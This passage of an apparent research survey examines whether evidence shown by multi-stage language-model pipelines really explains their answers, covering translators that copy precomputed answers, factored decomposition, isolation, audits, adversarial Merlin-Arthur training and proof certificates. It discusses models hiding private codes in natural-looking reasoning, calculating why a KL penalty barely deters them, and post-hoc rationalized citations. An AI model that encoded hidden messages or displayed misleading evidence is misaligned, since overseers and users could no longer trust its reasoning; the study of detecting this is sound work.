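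Readers who can't program will rely on the comments, but nothing in the main experiments forced the comments to match the code. A comment such as "check whether the loss exceeds the limit" could stand above a line that does something else, and the solver would execute only the code. On three of the four datasets that Lyu and colleagues examined, removing the comments made little difference to accuracy.

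### When the translator has already solved the problem

A program that only prints "B" also satisfies the guarantee, because the answer is the result of executing it, but the program doesn't explain the answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often models write programs like this. They asked three reasoning models to translate scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking problems into programs, and told them to leave the solving to the program. Another model then classified the 2,000 results, and they checked its judgments against human labels.

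In 85 percent of cases, the model's reasoning before it wrote the program already did some of the program's work, such as testing and ruling out meeting times. In 77 percent, that reasoning alone contained a complete answer. The translator therefore usually had an answer before it wrote the program, much like the selector that chooses an option before it passes on evidence.

Most programs did not use that answer. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9 percent) took something from the earlier reasoning:

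- 47 printed an answer without computing it.
- 88 computed an answer but had some of the model's earlier decisions written into them.
- 28 searched for an answer in an order, or with a preference, that led them to the one the model had already found.

The other programs searched independently. This is reassuring, because it means that a stage can contain an answer without passing it on.

When the reasoning contained a wrong answer, all 19 programs that copied it were wrong, while 32 percent of the 84 independent programs reached the correct answer. Another 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning. A model that misunderstands a problem can put the same misunderstanding into its reasoning and its program, and the solver will faithfully compute the wrong result. Checking outputs can't reveal copying when the answer is right, and all 26 programs that printed a correct answer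 without computing it passed.

Warnings in the prompt cut this behavior by only about a quarter. Hiding the values from the translator worked much better. The experimenters replaced every name, time and distance with a placeholder, such as "Person1" or "T1", and gave the program the real values only when it ran. Solving in the reasoning fell 97 percent, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

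This applies isolation to the translator instead of the answerer. A translator that never receives the values cannot work out the answer, so it can only describe the method. For the footbridge, it would write a test of whether the loss exceeds the limit without knowing that the loss is 14 percent and the limit is 10 percent. Amonkar and colleagues tried placeholders with only two models and two kinds of scheduling problem, where the values separate cleanly from the structure. Questions such as why the council acted have no such structure and no solver could answer them, so the answerer has to be a language model working from ordinary text.

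### Subquestions in separate contexts

Factored decomposition, the separate-context method in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, was an early attempt to make a language model rely on such text. One call breaks the question into subquestions. Separate calls answer them one at a time, and the first call can use the answers to revise its list. A final call answers the original question from the subquestions and their answers. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the system asks separately when each band formed, then compares the answers, 1996 and 2004.

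The experimenters compared this with a chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. They planted mistakes in the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed, and added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
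|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means the answer needed more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, since it was already present when the subquestions shared one context. Separate contexts mattered more for resisting the user's suggestion. With subquestions in one context, the model lost more accuracy than with a chain of thought, and with separate contexts it lost less than half as much. The calls that answered the subquestions never received the suggestion, so it could influence them only through the choice of subquestions.

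A loss of 9.2 points remained. The final call isn't isolated, because it receives the original question again, along with the options. It could ignore the subanswers and go along with the user's suggestion. A biased call could also have chosen subquestions that favored the suggested answer.

All three tests show whether the final answer depends on the text, but not whether it depends on the text in the right way. If a mistake in an irrelevant subanswer changed the final answer, that change would count as evidence of faithfulness, even though a sensible reader would have ignored the mistake.

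### Answering from the reasoning alone

Viteri and colleagues went further by removing the question before the final step and training the model to answer without it. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes several versions of the reasoning for each question. Training rewards the versions that make the right answer more probable than reasoning from a frozen copy of the original model does. Training also adjusts the answering step.

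On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the model that answered without seeing the question rose from 19.6 to 57.1 percent. Viteri and colleagues trained a second model the same way but let it see the question when it answered, and it reached 63.3 percent. The isolated model did slightly better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, at 79.9 against 78.6 percent. It trailed by the most on MMLU, at 55.5 against 68.7 percent. Averaged over five tasks, isolation lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

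Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting off the beginning or end. They measured how much more accuracy the isolated model lost than the model that could see the question. Averaged over all kinds and amounts of damage, the extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP (another set of word problems), 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On long sums, the isolated model lost 1.5 points less than the other model. Both models got about 98 percent of those sums right before the damage and depended on every digit, so seeing the question may have helped little.

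Viteri and colleagues take these losses as evidence that the reasoning contributes to the answer. The isolated model does depend on the reasoning, but the design ensures that, since the model has no other source for the details of the question. The size of the loss doesn't show which parts of the text the model used. On GSM8K, the largest extra loss, 10.5 points, came from cutting off the end, where a worked solution usually states its result. Such a cut would reduce the accuracy of a model that only copied the last number as well as one that followed every step.

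Replacing digits hardly separated the two models, with an average extra loss of 0.5 points across the five tasks. Random damage is also a crude test of reading, because a text with half its tokens missing is hard for anyone to use, whatever they normally pay attention to. Changing one intermediate figure while leaving the final line alone would be more informative, since it would show which of the two the answer follows.

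### Does training discourage hidden codes?

Viteri and colleagues reward the writing and answering steps together, and a selector and predictor trained this way can develop a private code. They acknowledge that such a code is possible in principle, but argue that it is discouraged by a penalty for text the original model would have been unlikely to write and by the general tendency of training to find simpler solutions.

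The penalty rules out gibberish but only weakly discourages a short code in natural-looking text. Suppose the original model's possible phrasings of its reasoning fall into four equally likely groups, and the trained model learns to signal the right one of four answers by using a phrasing from the matching group. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Restricting the model to one group in four gives a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. The training formula multiplies this by 0.1, giving a penalty of about 0.14.

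An answerer that could only guess among four options would give the right one a log probability of ln(1/4), or −1.39. A code that identified the answer with certainty would raise this to 0, a gain of 1.39, which is ten times the penalty. Training rescales the rewards within each batch, so the exact balance differs, but the penalty alone wouldn't outweigh the gain from encoding a multiple-choice answer.

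The better argument is that a private code is hard to find, because neither step gains from using one unless the other does too, while ordinary reasoning helps from the start. Results with other models support this. As training went on, the reasoning that Llama wrote for GSM8K problems also became more useful to Mistral, Phi 3.5 and GPT-2, which a private code would not have helped.

This shows that much of what the model learned to write is ordinary language. Llama might also be gaining a little from a code, since that wouldn't stop the other models' scores from rising too. Comparing the size of each model's gain would give a better estimate of how much a code contributes. If Llama could answer far more questions from the reasoning than an equally capable outside model could, the text would contain something only Llama could use.

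Viteri and colleagues think it unlikely that the model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification, but they "do not claim full faithfulness".

### What an isolated answerer can still do

Isolation would prevent the clearest failure in Somov and colleagues' experiments, because a grader that received only the completed rubric couldn't go back to the student's answer and restore the 7. But an isolated answerer can still fail to follow an edit. A small model may miscount the marks, and a larger one may answer from what it learned in training. On AVeriTeC, the yes-or-no questions often have to name the people and events in the claim, so a model that received only the questions and their answers might recognize the claim and return the verdict it remembered, even if one of the answers had been flipped.

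A program that receives only a list of true and false values can't do this, because the list doesn't contain the wording that would trigger the memory. Familiar phrases and unusual layouts can't affect its answer either. This is an advantage over any language model, but it requires a rule that turns the list into an answer.

Code can answer only part of the footbridge question. It can compare the measured loss with the limit and establish that the safety code required closure, and it would respond correctly to any change in either number. A language model would still have to decide whether that requirement was the council's reason for closing the bridge, because that is a judgment about people. If the system displayed the two steps separately, the resident could rely on the comparison and would know that the other step was the model's judgment.

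## How can one test or enforce that the stated evidence explains the answer?

No single test can show that the stated evidence explains an answer. An auditor has to check separately that the selector did not already decide the answer, that the answerer used the passed text for its meaning, and that each stated step follows from the ones before it. A system can also answer from the full source first and then look for sentences that yield the same answer. This guarantees that the sentences support the answer, but it gives up information-flow faithfulness.

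### An audit of 200 questions

Suppose an auditor has 200 reports like the one about the footbridge, each with a four-option question about a closure. (All figures in this audit are invented.) Both stages always choose the most probable token, so running the pipeline twice on the same report gives the same result. For each report, the auditor saves the answer and the sentences the selector passed on, then edits one sentence the selector left out. Each report gets one of three kinds of edit.

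The auditor then runs the pipeline on the edited report in two ways. In the first, code replaces the selector's output with the saved sentences. In the second, the selector runs again.

| Edit | Reports | Answers changed, saved sentences | Answers changed, selector rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a neutral detail, such as the cost of the inspection | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| Adds evidence against the answer, such as "Contractors replaced both worn hangers two weeks before the closure" | 60 | 0 | 24 |
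| Rewords a statement of the answer, such as the press notice, to name another option | 60 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 200 | 0 | 46 |

Information-flow faithfulness predicts the zeros. If the code is correct, the answerer received the same prompt before and after the edit, so its answer could not change. The zeros would also appear if the selector were dominant, or if the answerer ignored the evidence and relied on memory. They also don't fully verify the code, because none of these edits changed a report's title, so the auditor would have missed a template that inserts the title into the answerer's prompt. A better test keeps the saved sentences and replaces everything else with text from another report.

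The answer changed for 46 reports (23 percent), so in each of these a sentence outside the stated evidence affected the answer through the selector. Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that one counterexample proves leakage, and each of the 46 is a counterexample. The edited report still contains the sentences the selector first chose, unchanged, but the selector now passes on something else. However, a good selector also leaks in this sense, as the earlier discussion of relevance showed, so the auditor has to look at what changed.

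The 24 changes after new evidence are probably a good sign, since an engineer who learned that contractors had replaced the hangers would also reconsider. The 36 reports whose answers stayed the same deserve more attention. Suppose the selector passed on the new sentence in 15 of them, where the answerer may have had good reasons to keep its answer. In the other 21, the selector left the sentence out, so neither the answerer nor the resident received it. An auditor who counted only changed answers would miss these 21 omissions.

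The 19 changes after a reworded notice are the most suspicious. Suppose that in 5 of them the selector now includes the notice in the evidence, so the resident can see what the answer depends on. In the other 14, it leaves the notice out and selects different sentences that support the new answer, such as two about the painting schedule. Here the answer depended on a sentence that was missing from the resident's evidence both before and after the edit. A dominant selector would produce this pattern.

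Even these 14 cases are not proof. The painting schedule becomes more relevant to the question once the council's notice names repainting, so a selector might choose it without having settled on an answer. The auditor could test this by rewording the notice to name an option that nothing else in the report supports, such as the ownership dispute. A selector that weighs the evidence should still choose sentences 7 and 15, perhaps with the notice. If it instead chooses a stray mention of the bridge's owner, the notice almost certainly determined the answer.

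The 41 reports whose answers survived a reworded notice don't clear the selector either. It may have settled those answers from other sentences.

### Why the audit needs neutral edits

Any edit can change what a selector picks, regardless of the edit's meaning. In the invented audit, neutral edits changed about 4 percent of answers and reworded notices changed about 32 percent, so the content of the notice probably accounts for about 28 of those 32 percentage points.

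Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a test without such a baseline can be misleading. They repeated Wallat and colleagues' experiment, which planted a phrase from a model's answer in another document to see whether the model would cite that document. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four words from its answer in one of the five passages in its prompt.

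On real search queries, adding four words to the prompt made the model move its citation for 52 of 371 statements (14.0 percent) to a chosen passage that it had not originally cited. Across four datasets, the rate ranged from 2.9 to 14.8 percent. The baseline is zero because deleting the four words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer.

They also planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited those passages 79 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent without the planted words. The baseline was 100 percent because the experimenters had selected passages that the answers already cited, so the high rate after planting is not evidence of unfaithfulness. A stricter measure, which counted only citations attached to the statement in question, did find an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points.

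Khan and Bhuyan also found a problem with Wallat and colleagues' scoring, which counted only cases where the planted phrase reappeared in the new answer. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, the chosen words came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nobody had planted them, so their return doesn't show that planting had any effect. This is another reason to be careful with the 57 percent figure, although the two experiments also used very different models.

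### Withholding the question or the options

A designer can make a dominant selector less likely by giving the selector less information. Without the four options, the footbridge selector can't search for sentences that favor option B, but it can still infer "rust" from the press notice. The selector does need the question to tell which sentences are relevant.

One compromise is to add a call before the selector that receives the question but not the report, and writes a broad request such as "sentences about the bridge's condition, use and management before March". The selector then receives the report and the request. The first call therefore can't take an answer from the report, and the selector doesn't receive the resident's exact question. The first call could still guess the answer and request only sentences about rust, but the resident could notice this by reading the request.

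*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), by contrast, prompts its extractor to reason about how the passages lead to the answer before writing out the relevant information. This may produce better evidence, but it requires the extractor to settle on an answer first.

An auditor can also use withholding as a test by running the selector with and without the options and comparing the sentences it chooses. If the sentences are the same, the options did not affect the selection, though the selector may still have worked out the answer without them. Probing the selector's activations, as described earlier, could show whether they already encode the answer, but not whether the answer determined the selection.

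### Rewording the passed text and changing the answerer

A private code should stop working when somebody changes the signal and leaves the meaning alone. An auditor can test for one in several ways:

- Reorder the passed sentences, or put them into a standard layout. If the answer changes, it depended on order or format.
- Paraphrase the sentences. If the answer changes although the meaning hasn't, it depended on particular words or punctuation.
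- Give the passed text to an answerer from a different model family. If the new answerer does much worse than it does with evidence that people have chosen, the original answerer may be using something in the text that others can't.

A pipeline can fail each test even when the stated evidence explains its answer. Reordering sentences can change their meaning, as when "the second inspection" refers to the sentence before it. A paraphrase may turn "more than 10 percent" into "about 10 percent", so someone has to check the paraphrases. A different model may be worse at reading, which is why the last test needs the comparison with human-chosen evidence.

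A dominant selector passes all these tests. If the selector took B from the press notice and then chose sentences 7 and 15, those sentences still point to rust in any order or wording, and for any competent model. The tests show that the evidence supports the answer in a way other readers can follow, but they can't show why the selector chose that evidence. Deletion-based scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't either.

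Designers can also train against private codes. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, use one classifier, Arthur, and two selectors, Merlin and Morgana. Merlin chooses parts of the input to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana chooses parts to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur receives a selection with no indication of which selector made it, and may answer "Don't know!".

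In their example, sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and islands. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree that a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Morgana can exploit this code by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then learns not to trust either patch, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes boats from islands.

Two measurements on test data show how well this works. Completeness is how often Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's selections. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make him give a wrong one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if Arthur fails on at most a share ε of inputs, even against the best possible Morgana, then Merlin's selections fully determine the class within some set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs.

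The restriction to a set of inputs matters. Suppose there are 14 pictures in two classes. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fruit, and the seventh shows six fish. In the second class, six pictures show one fish each, and the seventh shows all six fruits. Merlin and Arthur can treat fruit as a sign of the first class and fish as a sign of the second. This fails only for the two pictures with six items, so ε is 2/14. Yet each fruit appears once in each class, so it is no evidence for either class unless those two pictures are left out.

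The theory also assumes two classes, and Wäldchen and colleagues tested it on two small datasets. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models that answer from retrieved documents. In this version, Merlin supplies helpful evidence, Morgana inserts misleading context, and the model learns to answer without knowing which of them supplied the text.

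This training doesn't prevent a dominant selector, but it restricts the evidence, because Merlin does badly if he relies on sentences that could just as easily support a wrong answer.

### Checking the steps

If the system writes out its reasoning, another model can check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Systems discussed earlier do this by translating the steps into logic, and others ask a model directly.

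A model that checks another model's work can repeat its mistakes. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) calls this confirmation bias and describes it as a problem for systems that use a language model to compare answers with retrieved evidence. An engineer could reduce the risk by giving the checker only the premises, asking what follows from them, and comparing its conclusion with the pipeline's.

Checkers can also succeed for the wrong reasons. *SURE-RAG* (2026) sorts answers into supported, refuted and insufficiently supported by the retrieved passages. A pilot experiment suggested that a checker could do well on such a test by using shortcuts, so the evaluation includes shortcut-only baselines and cases with swapped evidence. If a checker still approves a step after its premises are replaced with unrelated sentences, its approval is weak evidence that the original premises support the step.

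Even a perfect checker does not test the selector, because it would also accept a valid proof of an answer the selector had already chosen.

### What a formal certificate covers

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes some of these checks formal using Lean 4, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks mathematical proofs. Language models make the judgments, such as whether a sentence supports a claim. Lean then checks what ordinary code does with those judgments and issues a certificate that anyone can recheck without access to the models or their prompts.

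In the certificate for evidence, a model divides the answer into separate claims and gives each one a weight. Another model scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Code then compares each claim's highest support score and highest contradiction score with two thresholds. A claim is supported if only its support score reaches the threshold, contradicted if only its contradiction score does, contested if both do, and unknown if neither does.

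In this invented example for the footbridge, the report includes the sentence about replaced hangers, and the thresholds are 0.7 for support and 0.5 for contradiction.

| Claim | Weight | Highest support | Highest contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found a 14 percent loss in two hangers | 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Supported |
| The code requires closure above 10 percent | 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 | Supported |
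| The council closed the bridge because of rust | 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Contested |

The system may show the answer only if the supported claims have enough of the total weight and the contradicted and contested claims have little enough. Here the contested claim has half the weight, so the system must withhold the answer if the designer allows at most 10 percent.

Koomullil proves that whenever a certificate marks an answer as fit to show, the contradicted and contested weight is below the limit. The proof is almost immediate because every certificate must include a proof that its mark follows this rule. The theorem guarantees that the code applied the rule correctly to the scores, but not that the scores are right. Koomullil acknowledges this and names five assumptions about models, people or sampling that no proof in the framework can remove, including that the support scores are correct and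 that the list of claims matches the answer.

A second part of the framework can keep the certifiable claims and drop the rest. The resident would then read that the hangers had lost 14 percent and that the code requires closure above 10 percent, but not that rust was the council's reason. This is more honest than "B", but it doesn't answer the question.

In a test on HotpotQA questions, the certificate caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6 percent to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds of this test, so the result needs independent replication.

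In a pipeline, the scoring model should read the whole report. If the selector leaves out the sentence about replaced hangers and the certificate scores only the passed sentences, the third claim will come out as supported. Isolation can still hold, provided that the check only withholds claims and never has the answerer try again.

Lean could give stronger guarantees about the passed text than about its meaning. Code can compare strings, without any model's judgment, to establish that every passed sentence occurs in the report and that the answerer's prompt contains only the template, the question and those sentences. These are the conditions for verbatim selection and, together with the other conditions on the code, for information-flow faithfulness. This method cannot certify that the answerer *used* the sentences as a reader would, because Koomullil's framework verifies the computations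 around a model and not the model itself.

### Do the stages do what their names suggest?

Labels such as "selector" and "answerer" describe what each stage is supposed to do, and researchers can test whether it does that. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) does this for neural module networks, which answer a question by running a program made of small trained networks. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts.

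Engineers usually train modular networks only on the final answer, so the modules can divide the work differently than their names suggest. In one example, the network correctly judged a sentence false, but its "find" module had missed a dog because it was already doing some of the filtering. A reader of the program would expect "find dogs" to return every dog.

Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of every module for 536 examples, then used F1 to score the modules' outputs against these marks. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the modules could choose only from certain regions of each picture. They also tried several ways to make the modules keep to their roles.

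| Version | Accuracy of final answers (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module that also sees the image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counting module that also merges overlapping regions | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained on their own tasks | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module's input limited to its own words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

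The most accurate of these versions had the least faithful modules. Its counting module could see the image and so could do the finding and filtering itself, which left the earlier modules with little training pressure to learn those tasks. In another case, "find llamas" returned nothing because the representation of the word "llamas" also carried information about "eating", and none of the llamas in the picture were eating. Limiting the module's input to its own word solved the problem. Hiding the options from the footbridge selector follows the same principle, since it stops one stage from doing work that belongs to the next.

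Training modules on their own tasks raised F1 on new types of questions about text from 32.3 to 78.3, but the more faithful networks did not generalize better on images.

An engineer could test the footbridge pipeline in the same way. People would mark the relevant sentences in a sample of reports, and the engineer would compare them with the selector's choices. The engineer would also give the answerer the sentences people marked and check its answers. If the answerer does well with those sentences but badly with the selector's, the selector needs repair.

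But the comparison covers only outputs, so a dominant selector could match the human marks perfectly.

### Answering first and finding evidence afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design in which it doesn't matter that the system settled the answer early. They call it predict-select-verify:

1. A predictor *m*ₚ reads the full text *x* and gives an answer, ŷ = *m*ₚ(*x*).
2. A selector chooses a highlight *h*, a mask over the text.
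3. The predictor answers again from the highlighted text alone, and the system accepts the highlight only if *m*ₚ(*h* ⊙ *x*) = ŷ.

In the footbridge example, one call reads all 20 sentences and returns B. The selector proposes sentences 7 and 15, and a separate call that reads only those two also returns B. The resident's screen could truthfully display "The system answered B after reading the whole report. It also answers B from these two sentences."

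This design guarantees the three claims that make up evidencing: the highlighted text supports the decision, the system selected it after making the decision, and the same predictor would reach the same decision from that text alone. The display states that the answer came first, so a hidden early answer can no longer mislead the resident. The design also loses no accuracy, since the answer always comes from the full text. In the comparisons that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, systems that select before predicting made up to three times as many errors as models that read everything, although in two cases they made no more errors.

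This approach gives up information-flow faithfulness. Every sentence, including those about the press notice and the flood, was in the prompt when the model answered, so the resident can't conclude that B is based on the inspectors' measurements. Wallat and colleagues call citations that a system adds after its answer unfaithful by design, because the cited text did not cause the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call their highlights faithful because the system carries out the three steps it claims to. These judgments are compatible because they concern different claims about the same evidence.

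Verification can also be too easy to pass. If the predictor returns B for any text about a bridge, or for no text at all, any two sentences pass. A designer should therefore also run the predictor on random sentences, and accept a highlight only if it makes B clearly more likely than the random sentences do. Jacovi and Goldberg address the related problem that many different highlights may pass. They want the selector to explain why the answer is B *rather than* a specific alternative, because people usually ask for contrastive explanations. If the alternative is flood damage, the best evidence might include a sentence reporting that the piers were sound, which a search for evidence of rust would miss.

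Evidence that a system chooses to match an answer is one-sided. The sentence about replaced hangers would never appear on the resident's screen if it lowered the predictor's confidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by breaking a finished answer into claims and returning two sets of passages for each, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. The system then marks the claim as supported or refuted, or abstains. Each set should be small enough for a person to read, but large enough to include at least one relevant passage if the system retrieved one. An isolated selector could do something similar by passing on the best evidence for and against each option, leaving the answerer to choose between the options.

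Predict-select-verify lets a resident check whether the report contains good grounds for B, but not whether the system simply repeated the press office, because the display would be the same if it had.
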